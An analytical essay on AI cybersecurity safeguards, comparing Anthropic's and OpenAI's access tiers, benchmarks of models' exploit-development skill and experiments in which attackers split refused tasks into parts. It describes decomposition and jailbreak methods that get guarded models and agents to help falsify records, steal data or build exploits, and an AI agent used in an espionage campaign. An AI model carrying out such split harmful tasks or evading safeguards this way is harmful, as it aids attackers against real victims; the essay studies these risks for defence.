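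Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that cyber blocks fell again, by about 60%, with Fable 5.2 in November, while penetration testing and exploit generation stayed blocked. If the two percentages measured the same thing, only about a sixth of the original interventions would remain, but they probably don't quite, since the later one comes from early tests across several products. Even so, most of the interventions Anthropic removed evidently concerned work it was willing to allow. General users can now find flaws but not exploit them, so a proof of concept is close to the boundary, whichever side it falls on.

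### How OpenAI's policy compares

OpenAI's written rule defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use activities if the person has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. A legitimate scan of a company's network could therefore become abuse if the tester repeated it after their contract ended.

This is probably a more accurate account of wrongdoing than any list of tasks, because permission separates a penetration tester from a criminal hacker. But a model can't tell from a request whether the user has permission, so OpenAI also sorts work by level of access. It associates standard access with threat modelling, secure code review and patching. Daybreak Blue adds malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported vulnerabilities and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced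 authorised assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI presents these as the main uses of each level, so we can't tell from them exactly which requests its classifiers block.

Proofs of concept are hard to classify here too, because an engineer may use the same one to check a patch and to validate an exploit. Checking a patch belongs to Blue, the tier open to individuals. But for Daybreak's forerunner, OpenAI listed exploit validation, along with red teaming, as specialised work that might require additional approval.

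The companies' rules are more alike for the late stages. OpenAI has prohibited data exfiltration, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing, even for trusted users. In a letter dated 2 September and published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic excluded command and control, mass data exfiltration and ransomware from what verified users could do.

Anthropic seems to have loosened this since, because the list of activities it now forbids in every tier doesn't mention command and control. Red Team Access covers offensive tool development and adversary emulation (imitating a real attacker's methods). Most attackers would be hard to imitate convincingly without some of the techniques that Fable 5's classifiers prohibit. In exchange, Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For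 these users, the decision to allow a request depends much more on who they are than on what they ask.

### Source code and live systems

A safeguard can infer little about a user's purpose from source code. Anyone can download an open-source program, and the files look the same whether the reader maintains the program, depends on it or wants to attack someone who depends on it. The model responds with an explanation or more code, and at that point no one has been harmed.

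Action on a live system has a target. An AI agent working inside a network encounters machine names, real people's accounts and the data it is collecting, so its record might show that the machines belong to a hospital, or that the same user has moved on to a tenth company. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, which MITRE has catalogued by technique, Claude Code itself searched for privileged accounts and tried out stolen credentials. A reviewer of such a record can also ask whether the system's owner agreed to the action, which is a question with a definite answer.

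Acting against live systems also leaves evidence with other people. Greig reported that Amazon found signs of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell dating back to 17 October, four days before the vulnerabilities became public, but there is no comparable record of who was studying PHP's source code that week.

This evidence has gaps. If the model only writes code and a person runs it elsewhere, the developer's safeguards can examine only the programming. An authorised test can also produce much the same record as a crime, because testers deliberately imitate criminals.

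Anthropic also uses the difference by restricting what the user receives. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, and that the risk is much lower when they can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, gives enterprise customers the benefit of Mythos 5.2 even if they haven't joined the verification programme. Because its outputs are so narrow, Anthropic has less need to guess the purpose of each request. Some risk remains because a suggested patch shows where the flaw is, and other people may use the same code.

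### Catching misuse at the late stages

If early work looks innocent and late work doesn't, a developer could allow the early stages and rely on catching misuse later. Far fewer people want help with command and control than with debugging, so blocking it inconveniences fewer honest users, and many of those are professionals whose employers can vouch for them. Sun and colleagues' calculation also supports this approach, since it shows that a defender does best to block the necessary step that the fewest honest people request.

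But blocking a part disrupts an attack only if the attacker can't get that part elsewhere, and tools for the late stages are easy to find. An essay from IBM describes a long tradition in the security community in which one person publishes an attack technique, another builds a tool for it and a third works out how to detect it. Many defenders learned their trade from this shared work, and attackers have used it too. According to MITRE, the operators of the 2025 campaign obtained open-source penetration testing tools, including network scanners and password crackers, to use alongside the model.

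Some professionals already keep the sensitive stages away from cloud models. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit developer Crowdfense, says in the InternetUA article that his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions. They search for vulnerabilities and build exploits on their own systems for confidentiality, because an unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars. So a cloud provider's classifier never receives the requests that would look most like an attack.

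Late-stage blocks still have some value. A password cracker is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to use it on, and an AI agent can supply some of that knowledge and work on many targets at once. Blocking the agent slows the attacker and leaves him with more work, which may limit how many victims he reaches, but a skilled attacker can still carry on by hand.

PHP2Shell suggests that the middle stage of an attack may be the most useful to protect. Crashing the program was easy, and tools for what follows a break-in already existed, but most attackers lacked an exploit that worked on normally configured servers. Hutchins pointed out that someone had already built a scanner to identify vulnerable systems, so several groups probably had lists of targets ready and were waiting for a working exploit. Few ordinary programmers ever need such an exploit, and existing tools didn't provide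 it.

Anthropic's original rules for Fable 5 were consistent with this reasoning. They blocked exploit development and the search for very subtle flaws, even though searching comes early and looks like code review. In both cases the model could have given attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Because Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, more now depends on the block on exploit development.

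A barrier at the middle stage has to hold against the most capable attackers as well as the average ones, because one person who gets the missing piece from a model, or writes it without one, can pass it to everybody else. Andrew Obadiaru, head of security at the company Cobalt, warned Greig that once a working technique reaches the operators of botnets (networks of hijacked machines), defenders would have "days, not weeks" to catch up. Some flaws have no middle stage to protect. For example, anyone who knows about the shop's missing check can exploit it by ordering minus three kettles.

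## Capability tests: whether exploit skill can be separated from coding skill

If a developer could train a model to repair software well but attack it badly, request-level safeguards would matter much less. An attacker could still split a task and get good code for its ordinary parts, but the model would be little help with the specialised work of turning a crash into a working exploit. Whether anyone can build such a model depends on where exploit skill comes from. Developers can leave out any special training that teaches it, but if it is a by-product of learning to program, every better coding model will also be better at writing exploits.

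### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have this ability. They attributed it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also make the model better at patching flaws.

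Their broadest test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects and tried to cause the worst crash it could. The researchers graded the crashes on a five-tier severity scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, about what a simple proof of concept produces. Tier 5 is a complete hijack of the program's control flow, which lets the attacker choose which instructions the program runs next.

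Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once, but never tier 5, a complete hijack. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a little more than twice as many as either earlier model. It also reached tiers 3 and 4 a handful of times and tier 5 ten times, each on a different, fully patched target. Ten in 7,000 is still a low rate, but an attacker can run a model many times and may need only one success.

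Carlini and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training left the model to work overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning, but these anecdotes are weak evidence of how often that would happen.

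Academic benchmarks followed in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which tests exploit-building in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the benchmark from 41 known flaws. The model gets the patch for each flaw and 300 turns. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's sandbox, a barrier that stops an attacker who exploits a flaw in the engine from reaching deeper into the browser. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd researchers then checked the transcripts.

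ExploitGym, a larger benchmark led by university researchers, has 898 known flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Models had two hours per flaw, with optional security protections switched off. A third benchmark, Anthropic's SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In a simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million. Its lead was much smaller on this benchmark, at about 75% more than the next best model took.

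The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full takeover involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

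| Test | Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz projects | Complete hijacks, from about 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox | Working exploits, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws, out of 41, that let the model run any code it chose | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Intended flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

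Exploit development improved the most. Progress through a network, which also depends on exploring, planning and using stolen passwords, improved much less. AISI's network was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

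Hacking ability includes at least two skills, and the evidence for a jump in AI capability is much stronger for one of them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index for exploits and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equals. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

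AISI's results changed similarly. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported gains between versions of one model in the updated tests. A test of a model's cyber skill can therefore go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

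Epoch AI had no comparable index for finding flaws, because models already scored close to the maximum on the available benchmarks, so it had to use counts of reported vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of high and critical severity were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could spending, which rose at the same time. Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and people who search much more code will find more flaws even if their tools haven't improved.

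Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though that may be easier than finding them in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one more flaw, of low severity. A proper test of the improvement would give old and new models the same budget and code. The exploit benchmarks come much closer to that, which is why Epoch AI is confident about the improvement in exploits but undecided about discovery.

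The two skills also support each other. A model that can exploit a suspected flaw can confirm that it is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Removing exploit skill from a model would probably make its bug reports less reliable, so defenders would have to spend more time checking them.

### The argument that specialised training is responsible

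*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay posted four days after the announcement, proposes a different cause. It suggests that Mythos Preview was probably the first model a company had seriously trained to attack and defend software, and that this training accounts for most of the jump. The author had no inside information and called the argument highly speculative.

The training method would be reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. There is plenty of free software to practise on, and Anthropic had already built the necessary test environments for its coding agents. Mythos Preview's pattern of improvement also fits this kind of training. It improved enormously on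 cyber tests, substantially on software engineering and less in most other areas, whereas according to the essay, larger models should bring broad but modest gains.

Anthropic's statement doesn't rule this out. A company that never set out to teach hacking may still include hacking-like exercises in its usual training. If it then trains a larger model for longer on the same mixture, the model's exploit skill will rise along with its other skills. The company could truthfully say it "did not explicitly train" that skill, even though much of it came from practice on security tasks.

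Models whose developers withheld that practice provide better evidence. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 5, released in July, in which the company said it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. *It was in the system card* (onyxdigital.bearblog.dev) reports that Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52.4% of its 250 trials on the Firefox test that Anthropic had also run on Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Opus 4.8's rate was 8.8%. Specialised training can't easily explain this roughly sixfold increase, unless a good deal of security material was left in the ordinary coding data.

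The remaining gap to Mythos 5 suggests that exploit skill is partly separate from coding skill. Quartz (2026) reported that in another Anthropic test, based on OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the two models as comparable on many general evaluations, so the difference in exploit development is larger than you would expect from their general ability. But the models may differ in more than their cyber training, so the whole gap can't be attributed to Anthropic's decision.

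Anthropic had tried a more active approach in April with Claude Opus 4.7. During training, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on it and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to jcmunera.pages.dev, a personal site that called the gap intentional. But Opus 4.6, the previous model, had scored 74%, so at most the efforts kept the score level while the model improved in other areas. CyberGym is also a poor test of this approach, because defenders need to reproduce flaws as much as attackers do.

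### A strong coding model that was weak at exploits

Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seemed to show that a model's exploit skill can lag behind its coding skill without anyone intending it. The Decoder reported that K3 scored close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but far behind them on cyber tests.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), where The Decoder put the average of the leading American models at about 76%. K3 did not reach the top level, at which the attacker can run any code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack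 in one of ten attempts.

The Decoder suggested that distillation, training one model on the answers of another, might explain the gap. A model trained this way could learn plenty of ordinary programming but little exploit development if few of those answers covered it. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, thought the best closed models were ahead more in reliability than in basic security knowledge. They could keep a long operation coherent, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished result.

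If K3 lacked examples of exploits, withholding them should keep a model weak at exploit development. If it instead lacked persistence, training it to finish long coding projects might also make it good at developing exploits. Moonshot's next model provided some evidence about which explanation was right.

### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between the initial training on general text and the final reinforcement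 learning. Before the open-weight release, it removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with security protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to use the flaw to run arbitrary code. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

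With the full data, the new training raised the score by 57 percentage points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Percentage points understate the removal's effect this close to the maximum score, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Most of the improvement still remained on either measure.

The test may also have been small. All four scores fit a set of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved, although a multiple of 21 would fit equally well. If there were only 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is too large to dismiss as chance.

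The removal experiment is therefore better evidence that the filtering failed than of how much the removed data mattered. Even without the material Moonshot recognised as security-related, the model was far better at exploits than its predecessor. The most likely reason is that general practice at reading code, running programs and persisting through failures carries over to exploit development, as we would expect from Irregular's explanation of K3's weakness. Some security material may also have escaped the filter, since an ordinary bug report can teach much the same thing.

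Maier concluded that offensive skill emerges from general training data and wrote that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a little too strong, because Moonshot says its reinforcement learning included security tasks. Removing those tasks showed that they weren't necessary for most of the improvement, but they may still have contributed before Moonshot removed them. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, which probably learned something about security in its original training.

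The result also doesn't prove that the skills are inseparable, because Moonshot tested only one method and applied it late in the model's development. A company could remove security material from the start. It could also remove exercises in debugging crashes and managing memory, but engineers need those skills to repair software. To measure how much ordinary coding ability the model would lose, a developer would have to compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on ordinary coding tasks as well as on exploits.

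Coding scores can't replace a direct test of exploit skill, either. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3, while its score on the exploit test more than doubled. The two scales aren't comparable, but the coding result alone would have suggested a modest upgrade.

Moonshot's aim was also limited. Maier reported that the company didn't want its open-weight model to extend the frontier of cyber capability, and that it described K3.1 Pro as weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That goal is relative to other models, so a model could meet it and still be a highly capable tool for attackers. Other open-weight models were already close behind closed models by July, when AISI put recent ones four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Import AI (2026).

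### What withholding the training achieves

The 2026 results fit a mixture of the two explanations. General training now seems to teach a model much of exploit development, but models without specialised practice may still lag on the hardest part. The essay predicted that existing open models could approach Mythos Preview within a year, given the right reinforcement learning. That looks reasonable after K3.1 Pro, although K3.1 Pro got most of the way to Mythos Preview's level on Moonshot's test without training on the security tasks the essay considered decisive.

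Leaving out cyber training mainly delays a model's ability to develop exploits. According to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even in simulations with most defences disabled. By July, Opus 5, which had no training aimed at that skill, was producing a full Firefox exploit in about half of its trials.

If flagged requests fell back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the user would get a model that succeeds about three fifths as often as Mythos 5 on the Firefox test, and protection would depend much more on Opus 5's own safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, apart from the looser rule on source-code searches, and did not treat the model's lack of cyber training as a substitute for them.

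## Controlled experiments: how much refused help split requests recover

A person who splits a task benefits from a better model only if the separate answers can be combined into something that works. Researchers usually test this with two models. A weak model without safeguards plays the attacker, dividing the task and assembling the result, while a strong model with safeguards answers the parts without seeing the whole. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that attackers can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe on its own. In later experiments, researchers have tried to measure how much the attacker gains.

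### Measuring the gain

Brown and colleagues calculate misuse uplift, Δ, as the difference between two success rates on the same set of tasks, T:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak, unguarded model completes alone.

Suppose a test has 200 harmful tasks. The weak model alone completes 30 of them (15%). With answers from the guarded model it completes 70 (35%), so the uplift is 20 percentage points. If someone asks the guarded model outright to do the same tasks, it might complete only 4 (2%). A headline could report a jump from 2% to 35%, even though the attacker could already reach 15% without the guarded model.

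If the strong model would complete 130 tasks (65%) with its safeguards off, it would outperform the weaker model by 50 percentage points. Splitting recovered 20 of those points, so the attacker got back 40% of the refused help.

These numbers mean little unless the tasks meet three conditions. The tasks must be too hard for the weak model, or the attacker wouldn't need help. The guarded model must refuse them, or the attacker wouldn't need to split them. A strong model without safeguards must be able to do them, or a low score might reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the safeguards. Many existing tests fail the second condition. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading test of dangerous knowledge.

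They therefore built their own set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote existing questions into 4,800 more harmful candidates. Several strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of these, and Claude refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 biology questions also defeated the weak models in at least four of five attempts, so about 1% of the candidates survived. (An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, which would make the share even smaller.)

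The researchers kept questions that Claude refused, so a low direct score for Claude partly reflects how they filtered the questions. The answer key contains whatever the strong models agreed on, which isn't always correct.

### Fifty refused questions

The researchers allowed each method twelve calls to the guarded model per question. The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly, using the more successful of the paper's two main versions of splitting for most models.

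| Guarded model | Direct question | Best jailbreak tested | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting helped most with the models that refused most often. GPT-5 rose from 1.3% to 50.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.0% to 46.0%, while o3-mini, which seldom refused, gained only 3.5 points. GPT-5's result is stronger evidence than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's because the researchers hadn't used GPT-5 to choose the questions. GPT-5 also resisted jailbreaks much better than the older models, but its defences gave far less protection against splitting, even though it still refused about half of the parts.

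The jump overstates the attacker's gain, however. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a model that refuses nearly everything scores far below that. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored about 28% to 33% when it did every step itself. GPT-5's help raised that score by roughly 17 to 23 points, less than half of the 49-point difference between GPT-5's direct and split scores.

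Splitting lowered the score on ordinary questions that the strong model would answer anyway, presumably because the parts lost some of the context or the weak model misinterpreted the answers. This is good evidence that the gains on the harmful questions came from avoiding refusals. If splitting had worked by improving a model's reasoning, it should have raised scores on both sets.

These results come from 50 multiple-choice biology questions and models that are now old. With so few questions, a different selection could easily move a score near 50% by about seven points. The paper also includes a cybersecurity set of only 15 questions, where a single question is worth almost seven points. Splitting produced a smaller uplift there than in biology, partly because the models refused far fewer of the cyber questions. The set also tests knowledge of attacks rather than the ability to produce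 a working one.

How much a guarded model's help raises the score depends as much on the weak model as on the questions. In a smaller test, Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with much larger open-weight models. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the biology questions with or without GPT-5's help, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's help raised its score to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 34% alone because it refused many of the questions, and GPT-5's help raised that by 37 points. An attacker could remove those refusals, so part of that gain isn't real uplift.

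### Agents that carry out the parts

An attack requires a series of actions that each leave something usable for the next, while a multiple-choice question requires only one letter. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested AI agents on such multi-step work with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks. The agents work in a simulated company with a real database, code repository, file storage and chat service. Their tasks include falsifying audit records, tampering with invoices and stealing data. Each agent received every task whole and then, in a fresh copy of the company, as a series of parts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, so only the state of the company's systems carried over.

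Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks, but refused at least one part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and between 42.7% and 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh, the small open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% on whole tasks to 32.0% on split ones.

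These agents included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the drop in refusals isn't limited to the older models in Brown and colleagues' table. The grading is also more convincing because, for about three quarters of the checks, a program inspected the company's systems to see whether a particular change had happened. The parts therefore had to work together, at least enough for one action to leave the right file or database entry for the next.

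Refusals caused between 2.8% and 32.1% of failures on split tasks, depending on the agent, and mistakes in carrying out the work caused the rest. Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Kothamasu and colleagues attributed both results to overthinking.

DecompBench is less informative about misuse uplift because its unguarded comparison was a weak model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed. It refused nothing, completed none of the whole tasks and passed 5.9% of the individual checks. The tasks are hard for a small model from 2024, but attackers have better models. GLM-5.3, one of the six agents that refused most whole tasks, is open-weight. An attacker could run it with its refusals removed and might then complete many tasks without any guarded service.

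The researchers also did not test the strong models on whole tasks with their safeguards off. A short, clear instruction is easier to follow than a long one, so some of the increase may have come from simpler work rather than fewer refusals. Some parts were disguised as well as divided, so the results reflect both splitting and jailbreaking.

DecompBench's tasks are closer to an insider's abuse of office systems than to exploit development. For example, someone with access to a database can insert a false record without exploiting a memory flaw. The benchmark shows that agents will carry out harmful work when it is split into parts, but it doesn't test whether they can build the hardest piece of a technical attack.

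### Tests that run the finished exploit

In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave hacking tasks to small open-weight models with their refusals removed and let them consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 as they worked. Each consultation was a new session, so the consulted model couldn't connect one question with the next.

The team used 43 tasks from CyBench and 43 from BountyBench. CyBench tasks are hacking competition exercises in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden text, while BountyBench tasks use known flaws in real software projects. BountyBench's grader runs the submitted exploit on both the vulnerable version and the officially patched one. The exploit has to work on the first and fail on the second, so a plausible but broken answer gets no credit.

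The researchers selected tasks using the same logic as Brown and colleagues' filters. A task counted only if the strong model could solve it but refused to under a stricter policy that the researchers added, and if the small model had failed three attempts with the same software tools but no consultant. The table shows how many of these tasks each small model then solved with help.

| Small model | CyBench, with GPT-5.5 | CyBench, with Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, with Opus 4.8 |
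|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Help from a guarded model can turn a failed attempt into a working exploit, but this happened much less often on BountyBench than on CyBench. The three BountyBench tasks that Gemma-4-31B recovered were all in Python packages.

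Percentages from this table, such as 57% for 8 of 14, describe only the tasks that met the conditions. The uplift over a whole benchmark is smaller. Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, and GPT-5.5's help added three, an uplift of about 7 percentage points. On CyBench, the eight extra tasks are an uplift of about 19 points. Both figures could be slightly too low because the researchers didn't test assistance on tasks outside the selection. They could also be too high because every selected task got three fresh attempts after three failures, and some tasks could be solved on those attempts by luck, without the help making a difference.

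The assembling model mattered a great deal. Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B are similar in size and had the same consultants, but on one BountyBench task Gemma succeeded after three consultations, while Muse failed six times. In its three attempts with Opus 4.8, Muse made 66 consultations, 19 of which were refused. The assembler's ability probably matters for human attackers too, although a language model is an imperfect substitute for an inexperienced person.

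It is less clear how the experiment's results apply to real safeguards, because the refusals came from a policy the researchers added. Without that policy, but with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards still in place, GPT-5.5 solved 23 of the BountyBench tasks when asked directly, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to split them. Anthropic's automated attacks on Fable 5, which succeeded on only 5% of short cyber tasks, were closer to the conditions an attacker would face, but the two results are hard to compare because the tasks and attackers differed.

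One part of the Microsoft study, on biology, tested requests against OpenAI's own classifiers. Gemma-4-31B's written answers scored 62.3 out of 100 on average when it worked alone, 75.3 with the software tools and instructions, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. The tools and instructions therefore added about 13 points and GPT-5.5 about 8. If only the assisted attacker had been given the tools and instructions, the whole 21-point rise would have looked like an effect of splitting. Russinovich and colleagues also found that consulting GPT-5.5 tended to help less at the stages where the classifiers blocked more requests. This supports the idea that a filter can still protect the parts of a task that have few innocent uses.

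The advantage can disappear when the attacker's own model is good. In a test reported in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5 solved 90% of ten hard CyBench tasks by itself. It also solved 90% when it passed disguised parts of the work to GPT-5.2, so the misuse uplift was zero despite the high success rate.

In another test in the same paper, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the tasks alone, the strong model solved 44.4% directly, and the two together solved 63.9% with the most successful form of splitting. This conflicts with Brown and colleagues' finding that splitting lowers scores when the strong model is willing to answer. Dividing work into manageable steps may help with long agent tasks but not with multiple-choice questions. The benefit also depends on how the tasks are split, since another form of splitting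 solved only 27.8%.

### From correct parts to a working exploit

A single error matters more in exploit development than in most of these tests. Someone answering a multiple-choice question can get two of six parts wrong and still pick the right letter, but one wrong assumption about memory layout can make an exploit crash. If a job has ten parts and each is independently right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. At 95% each, that rises to 60%.

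That calculation underestimates the chances of an attacker who can test his work. When a program crashes, he gets clues about what went wrong and can ask another question, whereas a biology question gives no such feedback. He still has to understand the clues, and Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma-4-31B seem to have differed in how well they did this.

*CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether agents given a patch to a compiled program can recover the flaw it repaired and write a working exploit. In single runs on 20 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent recovered the flaw 68.3% of the time but produced a working exploit only 11.7% of the time. An average run took about 2.7 hours and 354 calls to the model. Codex could see the whole task throughout, so it didn't also have to combine answers from separate conversations.

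An attacker could therefore get good help with most of the early parts and still be far from an exploit. The specialised work in the middle is also harder to present as ordinary programming, so a filter is more likely to recognise it. For both reasons, recovery rates from biology questions or office tasks probably overstate how much splitting helps against a browser or an operating system. They are a better guide for flaws like the online shop's missing check, where the proof of concept is almost the same as the attack.

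The drop in refusals is the finding that generalizes best, since it appeared with both questions and agents and in models from several companies. Uplift is much harder to predict because better open-weight models affect it in opposite ways. They assemble parts more reliably, as the two Gemma models show, but they also leave fewer tasks for which the attacker needs a guarded model. The attackers who gain most may be those whose own model is good enough to use the guarded model's answers but not to produce them.

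### The experiment that would settle it

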